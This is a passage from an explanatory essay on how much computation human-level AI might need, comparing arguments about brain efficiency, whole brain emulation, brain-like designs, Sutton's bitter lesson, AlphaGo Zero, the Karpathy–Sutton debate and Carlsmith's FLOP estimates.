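Byrnes's own objection concerns memory and is harder to avoid. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, and even a superintelligent programmer cannot fit more information into that space. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for anyone to understand it as well as people do with so little stored knowledge. A program could try to rederive facts when it needed them instead of storing them, but the 286 is probably too slow. He first estimated that an adult's brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information and later raised this limit to 100, which is more than 6,000 times what the chip can address. A mind might need much less. The objection also applies to most home computers in 1995, which had 16 megabytes of memory or less, although their hard disks held more.

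Neither objection proves Yudkowsky wrong, and Byrnes calls the one about memory a hunch. But the claim that the brain uses a million times more computation than necessary needs evidence for that figure, and the arguments about evolution do not provide it.

### How far from the best?

A single better design for a single task, such as a pocket calculator for arithmetic, is enough to show that the brain is not optimal. Yudkowsky also points out that the mathematician John von Neumann was far more than twice as productive in science as an average person of his day, apparently without a brain twice the size. An average brain is therefore not the best that evolution could make from that much tissue, at least for science. Showing that the brain is many orders of magnitude worse than the best design would require building a program that does the same work with much less computation, or proving that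 one exists. People have done this for narrow tasks such as chess, but not for everything a person can do.

Defenders of the brain's design reply that most of it is old. Mammals had a cortex long before there were people, and its basic circuit repeats across areas with very different functions. Cannell argues that such an old and widely used circuit should be close to the best possible, and that there is more room for improvement in the newer, large-scale arrangement of the human brain. Yudkowsky's own account partly supports this, since he describes human intelligence as icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. The argument that evolution lacked time therefore applies mainly to what humans added. But the cortex's age doesn't answer his other arguments. The cortex has always consisted of slow neurons and evolved by small steps, and for most of its history it was guiding animals rather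 than doing mathematics.

Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain contains so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to match its efficiency. But when people propose some other way for intelligence to work, he usually concludes that the brain already does it or does something better. He thinks removing functions that a machine would not need, such as smell, would save perhaps a factor of two rather than several orders of magnitude. He expects a larger but uncertain gain from wiring that suits science better, because people have hardly evolved since science began.

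His factor of two is an informal judgement based on the alternatives that researchers have proposed in only a few decades, often borrowing ideas from the brain. In his discussion with Cannell, Byrnes himself was unwilling to assume that intelligence requires about as much work as the brain does.

### Whether anyone can find the better algorithm

Even if an undiscovered algorithm would let today's computers do far more than they do now, people may not find it soon. One forum user compared this to sending a modern engineer back to ancient Greece. The engineer could build amazing devices with the materials available then, but that does not mean the Greeks were about to invent them.

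Yudkowsky describes, but rejects, a pessimistic view of the search for better ways of thinking. For most interesting problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance multiplies the computation needed. The number of possible solutions is immense, and researchers find the easy ones first. If finding better ways of thinking is similar, progress could stall well before it reaches the best design.

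He replies that evolution's record shows no such slowdown. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolving from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as evolving from small-brained ancestors to *Homo erectus*. If a process without foresight could keep making progress, engineers who can plan ahead should find it easier to do so.

Evolution may have been lucky, though. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to notice, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy. Discussing an analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, Yudkowsky compares evolution to a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, any of which would normally take longer than that. Most fail. The few who succeed will typically have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one was ten times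 harder than another, because anyone who spent much longer on one lock ran out of time. Very difficult steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly across the history of life. The few million years between humans and their small-brained ancestors are too short to be one of these steps, so this last stretch was probably no harder than its length suggests. There could still have been a very difficult step much earlier, before animals had the intelligence of a mouse.

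This is a reasonable argument that people can build minds as good as their own, and probably better ones, but a weaker argument that they can do so with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation. Human ancestors' brains grew as they became more intelligent, and selection never produced an animal with a mouse-sized brain that could think like a person. Yudkowsky's estimate for the 1995 computer also doesn't help predict how much computation the first human-level machines will need, since he expected the search to take at least a century.

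## The view that copying the brain is the easiest route

If a better algorithm could take a century to find, developers might make faster progress by copying the brain, even if its design is mediocre. The brain already works, and researchers can study how it does.

Copying the brain can mean two different projects. Whole brain emulation reproduces a particular brain in software by simulating its cells and connections. It requires an enormous amount of measurement but little theory of intelligence. A brain-like design uses the brain's principles of learning and organisation without simulating its cells, and requires a theory that neuroscientists do not yet have.

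### Whole brain emulation

Emulation appeals to people because researchers could copy a brain without knowing how it reasons, just as a typist can copy a letter in a language she cannot read if she gets every character right. Researchers would only need to know how each kind of cell responds to its inputs and which cells connect to which.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how to copy a brain. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal's brain, using electrodes or fluorescent markers. After the animal dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Programmers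 then give each neuron an equation, use the recordings to set its unknown quantities, and run the whole network, ideally with a simulated body.

The report uses "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, or could report that there was none.

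So far, researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals, including the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 in its brain. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its about 16,000 cells.

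Mapping brains has become much cheaper. The original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Photographing it would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Nearly all of the total is human labour, so better software could greatly reduce it. Zanichelli and colleagues think the latest software has already made checking about as cheap as the photographs.

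Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because a living brain doesn't stay the same while researchers photograph it, as a preserved one does. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best coverage, about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, comes from methods that usually take only a few pictures per second and miss individual spikes. Physical limits make complete recordings of a human brain unlikely for the foreseeable future. Emulating a human brain would therefore require working out how its cells behave from their structure, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

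It is also unclear which details of the brain a copy needs to reproduce. Neurons and synapses might be enough, or an emulation might also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the many small proteins that neurons use as signals.

### What the fruit-fly models reproduced

A fly's brain is small enough to simulate on a single graphics chip, so it is a good test of how much a wiring map, or connectome, can explain. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the brain emulation report, and his colleagues published a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The team took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, and used earlier predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether it excites or inhibits the others.

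The remaining unknown was the strength of a single synapse, which the researchers assumed was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that when the sugar sensors fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate, which is a realistic response to sugar.

They then compared the model with real flies by measuring which neurons became active and by silencing or stimulating particular cells. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and how flies clean their antennae, 91% were correct. The model also suggested that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

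This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that a good map can replace a lot of theory. But both behaviours are simple responses that biologists had already studied closely, and the researchers had tuned the model on one of them. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly. It treats dopamine as simple excitation, although dopamine's effects in the brain are much more varied. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn. It has no body, so it can predict that a motor neuron will fire but not how the fly will move.

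In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in part of the fly's visual system. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the model to detect motion in film clips by adjusting properties such as how strongly one type of cell affects another. With the correct wiring, but not without it, the model's cells came to respond much like real ones, some of which react most strongly to movement in a particular direction.

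The training was possible because biologists already knew that this part of the brain detects motion. To use the same method on the human frontal cortex, researchers would first need a theory of what it computes, and emulation was supposed to make such theories unnecessary.

Other teams have built detailed virtual flies that walk, groom themselves and fly. Most use fairly simple artificial networks to control the body, so a lifelike animation of a fly is not evidence that anyone has copied its brain. However, the 2024 version of one virtual fly, NeuroMechFly, used Lappalainen's visual model to follow another fly.

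Attempts to model the roundworm have been more discouraging. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nearly 40 years later, models of its 302 neurons reproduced only basic behaviours and predicted only a few seconds ahead. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and modellers do not know how much this matters.

Progress on brain emulation may have been slow partly because so few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide do so directly. But the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts an emulation of a human brain "a few decades away". On that estimate, emulation will be the quickest route to machine intelligence only if no other approach succeeds in the next few decades.

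### A simple core of intelligence

Before anyone can emulate a human brain, researchers may learn enough about how it works to write a program that uses the same principles. Byrnes expects those principles to be fairly simple. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from experience during an animal's life, much like an artificial neural network that starts with random parameters. The steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains innate drives such as hunger and curiosity and sends the signals that guide learning.

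Byrnes thinks developers would have to reproduce the learning subsystem but only a small part of the steering subsystem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he guesses that a machine would need curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human speech, but not hunger or a fear of spiders. He doubts it would need sympathy or a sense of fairness either, because some people who lack them are highly intelligent. Leaving these out would save work, but it worries him because the resulting machine could be very capable and not care about people.

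Byrnes also thinks developers could build a brain-like machine without fully understanding the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he compares this to training an image-recognition network, which engineers can do without knowing what each of its millions of parameters does.

In June 2025 he argued that intelligence has a fairly simple core that large language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. This one design let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the African savannah. The same design lets people learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice.

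He thinks developers of language models make up for the missing core with vast amounts of computation and training for individual tasks. He guesses that a machine with the right algorithm could match a person while running on something like a single gaming graphics chip. Once such a program did anything impressive, he guesses, 30 person-years of work or less would turn it into a superintelligence.

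One reader objected that brains are messier than language models, so they are an odd example of a simpler core. Another suspected that the cortex works roughly as language models do, building a model of the world by making predictions, and that language models mainly lack something like the older parts of the brain. If so, developers may need to add to existing systems rather than replace them.

The Asterisk essayist has thought since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, which are measures of error that learning tries to reduce, and that they train different parts of the cortex. If so, the learning algorithm could be simple but need many cost functions to specify what it should learn. Byrnes's estimate of the work involved depends on a machine needing only a few of them.

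### Borrowing ideas from animals

Many researchers want only particular ideas from the brain. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues gave two reasons to study it. Brain research can suggest new algorithms. It can also support existing ones, because a method engineers have already tried is probably worth developing if biologists find that the brain uses something like it.

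One example is experience replay. When a rat rests, its hippocampus repeats patterns of activity from earlier experiences. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games similarly stored its past experiences and learned from them repeatedly, which made training more stable. Its programmers used this one idea without copying the rest of the hippocampus.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues called for a larger research programme in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must handle the physical world as skilfully as a real one. They wanted researchers to concentrate on abilities that all animals share, which evolved over more than 500 million years, rather than on language and games. But language models learned to write prose and computer programs without first learning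 to walk, so machines can evidently acquire some human abilities without first acquiring animal skills.

The US government's MICrONS programme, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, tried to derive algorithms from the brain's wiring. It produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex, which is valuable to neuroscientists but has not yet given AI developers a widely used method. The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, whose writing influenced Byrnes, is trying to reverse-engineer the cortex directly.

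Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, takes inspiration from how animals learn rather than from their anatomy. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, he says, because she already knows how objects move. In 2022 he proposed a machine with built-in signals similar to pain and hunger, and a "world model" that predicts the results of its actions. The signals serve much the same purpose as Byrnes's steering subsystem.

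LeCun wants the world model to predict a simplified description of what comes next in a video rather than every pixel, and to ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of video. After further training on only about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, it could plan simple tasks, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data.

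This supports LeCun's method, but a million hours is more than a century of continuous viewing, and no animal needs that much. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and now pursues the same programme at a company he founded, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Even if the programme succeeds, it will be weak evidence for copying the brain, because it borrows the general outline of animal learning but little of the brain's machinery.

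### What a small genome can tell us

One reason to expect the brain's principles to be simple enough to write down is that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Michael Nielsen, in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, estimates how much of the genome might matter by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their DNA differs at about 125 million base pairs. Each base pair can be any of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the difference amounts to 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, the genetic difference between the two brains would fill about 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles. One person might never understand all of it, but a group could divide up the work.

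Nielsen acknowledges that "half" is an assumption. The calculation also leaves out everything humans and chimpanzees share, which could include most of what makes intelligence possible, though he guesses that it doesn't.

An experiment on ferrets suggests that some of the brain's principles are very general. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team reported rerouting the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. This area developed a map of visual orientations like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. The ferrets could learn to respond differently to lights from different directions. The same learning process can apparently handle both senses, but the tests measured only crude vision.

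The AI researcher Marvin Minsky, by contrast, thought intelligence came from the structural diversity of the brain's hundreds of regions rather than from any single principle. Nielsen replied that one set of principles could still explain all the regions, just as gravity explains the motion of both comets and planets. He considers the question open and does not expect anyone to find an intelligent program of a thousand lines or fewer. He favours searching for simple principles mainly because he thinks optimists discover more.

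Zador thinks the genome contains much more than a learning rule. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he pointed out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Their genes must produce brains that already work, probably through compact rules about which cell types connect to each other.

In 2024 he and his colleagues showed that this is possible in artificial networks by compressing the parameters of trained networks by several orders of magnitude. The compressed versions could perform nearly as well as the originals without further training. A small genome can therefore hold many inherited skills. Developers who copied only the brain's learning rule would have to replace those skills with training or their own designs.

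The size of the genome is also a poor measure of how long a program would have to be. Genes work only inside a cell that can already interpret them, and the same instructions might take much more space on a computer. Even at the genome's own size of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, the program would be far longer than the code that trains a large language model. The argument gives some reason to think that short learning programs can produce intelligence, but none to think that the brain's is the easiest to find.

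### Evolution's success as evidence

People also argue that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They object that it overlooks a selection effect. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would see that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it did so on just one suitable planet in a trillion.

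How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence. One approach is to treat yourself as a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Every observer lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so you learn nothing from living on one. Another approach is to treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. This favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, so the original argument largely survives. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect may weaken the argument moderately or not at all, depending on the correct approach.

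They also looked for evidence that the selection effect distorts less. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving abilities separately from humans. People could have asked how hard intelligence was to evolve even if no clever octopus had ever existed, so the octopus's abilities are better evidence that some of the steps were fairly easy. But no octopus or crow has developed science, and the common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, so the comparison can't show how hard neurons were to evolve.

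Evolution also had far more opportunities to experiment than engineers do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution's search in a one-year simulation would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Today's fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The selection effect weakens the case for copying the brain much less than the case for inventing intelligence from scratch. Even if human intelligence was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, it exists now, and researchers can study it without repeating evolution's search.

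### The missing algorithm

Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century and still do not know what algorithm it uses, a point Byrnes accepts. They have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and the programs that test these theories can do very little. If any of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that sees, plans and reasons like a person.

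Byrnes denies that the long search for the algorithm proves it is complicated. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof may still be elegant. Researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework. He also expects rapid progress once someone understands the cortex in outline, because neuroscientists have already published about 100,000 papers on its details.

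This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks a simple algorithm cannot exist, but it does not show that copying the brain is easy, because somebody still has to discover the algorithm. Byrnes expects the engineering to take only a couple more years once researchers have the full algorithm. He estimates that the whole process will take 5 to 25 years, though he does not rule out a shorter or longer time. Much of that range comes from not knowing how long the discovery will take.

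Developers of large language models started from artificial neurons, a drastic simplification of real ones that dates from the 1940s, and made most of their later progress without knowing how the cortex works. It is still uncertain whether their approach can match everything people do, but it has already produced much more capable systems than any attempt to copy the brain.

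## The view that general learning methods need no human model

Developers built today's language models with a method that keeps improving with more computing power. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that such methods eventually beat their rivals by a large margin across 70 years of AI research. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to prefer those that earn a numerical reward.

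He explains this by the falling price of computation. Researchers usually treat the available computing power as fixed, so they try to improve a program by writing their own knowledge into it. This works at first, but computation gets exponentially cheaper, and a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the hand-built one. If the price halves every two years, a method that needs 100 times as much computation as its rival will cost in about 13 years what the rival costs today.

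Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can use almost unlimited computation. Search means examining huge numbers of possible moves or solutions, and learning means adjusting a program to fit data or experience.

Chess was an early case, and speech recognition was similar. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a competition between speech programs. Some entrants built in what they knew about words, the sounds of language and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimate from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. The statistical programs did much more computation and won. Neural networks later did better still, with even less built-in knowledge.

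In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or, as Marr did, to describe objects as arrangements of cylinders. Modern networks learn for themselves which features of a picture matter. Sutton chose these examples to fit his argument, but Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found the same pattern in 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference.

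### What the lesson rules out

Sutton warns researchers against building "how we think we think" into AI systems. People have only a rough idea of how they recognise a face or choose a chess move, so a program based on their account will contain their mistakes. He also thinks the contents of a mind, such as its ideas about space, objects and other people, are too complex for anyone to write down. He therefore wants programmers to build in only the methods that let a machine discover these things for itself.

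This argument counts against copying human reasoning, but not against copying how brains learn. Sutton wants machines that "can discover like we can", and a brain-like learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes hopes to find could give them that ability.

The lesson also has no bearing on whether the brain is efficient. The winning methods in Sutton's examples usually needed more computation than the losing ones, and they won because computation became cheap. Even if the brain's design were the best possible, engineers might find it easier to buy more chips than to work out how the brain works.

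### AlphaGo with and without human games

Go is a board game with too many possible positions for a program to examine them all. To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict expert moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. With these predictions, the program had to consider only a few plausible moves out of the 200 or more that the rules usually allow. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, the program used both networks to guide its search through possible continuations.

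AlphaGo defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016 (acolyer, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, blog post, 2017).

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Its designers removed the human games and the hand-written knowledge of tactics, and combined the two networks into one, which began with random parameters. The program learned by repeating a simple cycle:

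1. It plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to examine.
2. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the eventual winner.
4. The improved network makes the search stronger in the next game.

After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that programs based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

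DeepMind had also improved the network's design, so the match alone does not prove that human games were holding the program back. For a fairer comparison, its researchers trained the new network on human games. This version predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it had learned their weaknesses along with their skill, and AlphaGo Zero was playing better Go within a day of training.

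AlphaGo, which learned from human games, came about a year and a half before AlphaGo Zero, which did not use them. Human knowledge helped AlphaGo beat the champion sooner but then limited further progress, which largely fits Sutton's argument. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and the rules determine who has won. Most human work cannot be simulated perfectly, and no fixed rules determine whether it has succeeded.

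### Sutton's criticism of language models

Large language models fit this history only in part. Their learning method is general and they improve with more computation, which is why many AI researchers cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build bigger ones. But they learn from text that people wrote, which gives them an enormous amount of human knowledge.

Sutton thinks language models are a dead end. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He also thinks it has no real goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right answer, so a model in use can't discover its mistakes and learn from them. He expects language models to run short of human text and systems that learn from their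 own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

Patel objected that developers already give models goals by training them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because a machine can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions, while it has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. This distinction is fair, but it weakens his original criticism, because a model rewarded for correct proofs does have a goal, at least during that part of its training.

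They also disagreed about whether human text is a good place to start. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared it to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach human-level intelligence first and then help build successors closer to what Sutton has in mind. Sutton accepts that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but he says that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to people who use more scalable methods. DeepMind's Go programs give each view some support, since DeepMind beat the champion with a program that learned from human games, then built a much stronger one without them.

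Sutton would prefer a machine that learns throughout its life from what it senses, what it does and what reward it receives. Because many rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them, the machine would need a way to judge its progress. He proposes that it keep predicting its eventual success. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and that increase serves as an immediate reward for the capture. He thinks a company founder can learn the same way from small signs of success, years before making any money.

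Sutton takes this picture of learning from animals. He said that squirrels never go to school and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. Patel answered that no squirrel has gone to the moon, and that people survive largely by imitating skills that earlier generations discovered, such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Sutton agreed that imitation matters but called it a small addition to trial and error. He therefore considers animal learning an excellent model for machines, though he rejects human reasoning as one.

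### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton a few days later in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He agreed that people heavily influence language models, since they write the text the models learn from, select the examples for later training and design the tasks for reinforcement learning. But he doubted that anyone knows of a single algorithm that could learn everything from experience alone.

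People usually cite AlphaZero and animals to show that such an algorithm is possible, but Karpathy accepts neither example. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. He considers Go so simple and self-contained that it is basically a harder version of tic-tac-toe. As for animals, a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, which it could never do if it had to discover walking by twitching its muscles at random. As with Zador's colts, evolution has already produced most of the ability.

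Engineers cannot repeat evolution, but they can train a network on internet text. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution" because it gives the network a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, he worked on a program without this starting point that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that such a program stumbles around and earns rewards too rarely to learn anything. Developers now build such programs on top of language models, and they work much better.

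Karpathy concludes that developers are making "ghosts" rather than animals: imperfect imitations of humanity, distilled from its documents, with a different starting point from any living creature. He thinks later training might make them more like animals. He also suggests that ghosts may be to animals what aircraft are to birds, and that they might become even stranger and still be extremely useful.

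Patel questioned the comparison with evolution. He argued that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must have supplied mainly a way of learning, while training on text supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that training supplies both, because a network that learns to predict text also develops general methods for solving problems and for learning from the examples in a user's request. He suspects that the memorised facts are a hindrance, and would like to remove many of them and keep only what he calls the "cognitive core".

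The failed web program is good evidence that general learning methods need a starting point, but much weaker evidence that the starting point must be human text, since nobody has thoroughly tried every alternative. Karpathy says there is a substantial chance that he is wrong.

### Hinton on knowledge and connections

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building neural networks to learn how the brain works. According to his University of Toronto profile, his aim is to find an efficient learning procedure and show that the brain uses it to learn to see. By 2023 he had come to suspect that the networks' learning procedure was better than the brain's.

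He explained why in an interview with CBS News. The largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet they held far more knowledge than any person. He concluded that they must have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". According to Fortune (2023), he thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one human.

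Backpropagation works backwards from a wrong answer to calculate the correction that each connection needs. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain can do exactly this, because nerve fibres carry signals in one direction and no known mechanism would send such precise corrections back.

Digital networks can also share what they learn, an advantage Hinton often stresses. A company can train thousands of copies of a network on different data and then combine the changes to their connections, so that each copy benefits from what the others learned. People can share knowledge only by talking, writing or demonstrating, which is far slower.

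Hinton's comparison has a weakness, however. A brain needs connections to see, move and remember its own life, as well as to store facts. Brains are also short of experience, whereas models are short of connections. Patel mentions a version of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. That is more than 200 tokens per parameter, so the model had to compress its training data. A person who lives for 80 years has about 40,000 synapses for every second of life. Brains may have evolved under little pressure to store knowledge compactly and much more pressure to learn from few examples, which Hinton agrees people do better than models.

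His argument still shows that the number of connections in the brain is a poor guide to how many a machine needs to store a given amount of knowledge.

### What general methods owe to the brain

General learning methods draw more on the brain than Sutton's history suggests. Besides using artificial neurons, which imitate real ones, they rely on other ideas from neuroscience. Sutton says modern vision networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image, but Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of that idea on studies of the visual cortex in cats. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* points out that neuroscience also gave AI the idea that learning consists of changing the strength of connections.

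If these ideas came from brain research, more may follow. Zador argues in *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, published in The Transmitter, that reverse-engineering the brain is the most natural strategy for building a machine that can do everything people can. He notes that no AI system can stalk an antelope or spin a web.

Defenders of general methods can accept this history, because the borrowed ideas were few and very simple. Much of what followed came from engineering. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 to improve machine translation. Karpathy thinks it may resemble a piece of cortex, since it can learn equally well from text, sound or video, but he says researchers found it by accident. If so, they reproduced a useful feature of the brain without trying to copy it.

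A more serious possibility is that developers use so much computation because they lack some principle that the brain has. Byrnes believes this, and Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that current methods are bad at generalising, or applying what they learned in one situation to another. Training adjusts a network until it solves the problems it has seen, but nothing in training favours solutions that will also work on new ones. Researchers tinker with the network until it happens to generalise well. Training it on something new can also erase what it learned before.

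Patel thought this too pessimistic, since models that once struggled with simple sums could now solve Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows exactly what the models saw in training, and that some problems may be solvable in only one way, in which case finding it does not count as good generalisation. Neither could settle the matter with the evidence available.

Even if a principle is missing, computation may be an adequate substitute. Adding computation is wasteful, but it may still be easier than finding the principle, because a company can't order a scientific discovery the way it orders chips. This argument fails if money, electricity or data run out before machines can do everything people can. Sutton told Patel that his lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

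### Whatever scales on the available chips

On this view, developers will build human-level machines with whichever method improves most reliably with more computation on hardware they can buy. The transformer's success fits this prediction. During training it processes all the words in a passage at once, which suits the parallel design of graphics chips. Earlier language networks processed one word after another, as people do when they read, and left much of a chip's capacity unused.

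On this view, the brain-based figure X has no special importance. Developers choose a method for how well it runs on their chips and how much it improves with more of them, and neither depends on how many operations a brain performs. If Hinton is right about connections, a finished model might need less computation than a brain to answer a question, even if training it took far more than any brain uses in a lifetime.

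## How much computation and energy human-level thinking needs

Estimates of the brain's computation differ so widely that a language model writing an answer might be doing as much computation as a brain, or only a hundred-millionth as much. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts to find out how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a human brain does. He compared four methods:

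- The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's cells.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up from it.
- The limit method works out a ceiling from the brain's power supply and the laws of physics.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around.

He relies mostly on the first.

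### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to others. A program that reproduces this signalling can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most signalling happens when a spike reaches a synapse, so Carlsmith multiplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
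| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Neurons probably fire much less often than many earlier estimates assumed, some of which used 100 spikes per second. The main evidence is the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Direct recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the many that rarely fire.

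The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which each spike requires a single addition: the synapse's weight is added to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a real neuron, the effect of a spike builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one engineer whom Carlsmith cites allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for complications he may have missed.

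The program must also calculate when each neuron fires. This can take substantial computation even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because the program may have to update each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more, while it updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic description of the electric currents in a neuron, takes about a million FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹⁷ for 100 billion neurons. A simpler model by Izhikevich reproduces many of the same firing patterns with a total of about 10¹⁵. Even simpler models might need only 10¹³, so Carlsmith's range for firing is the same as his range for synapses.

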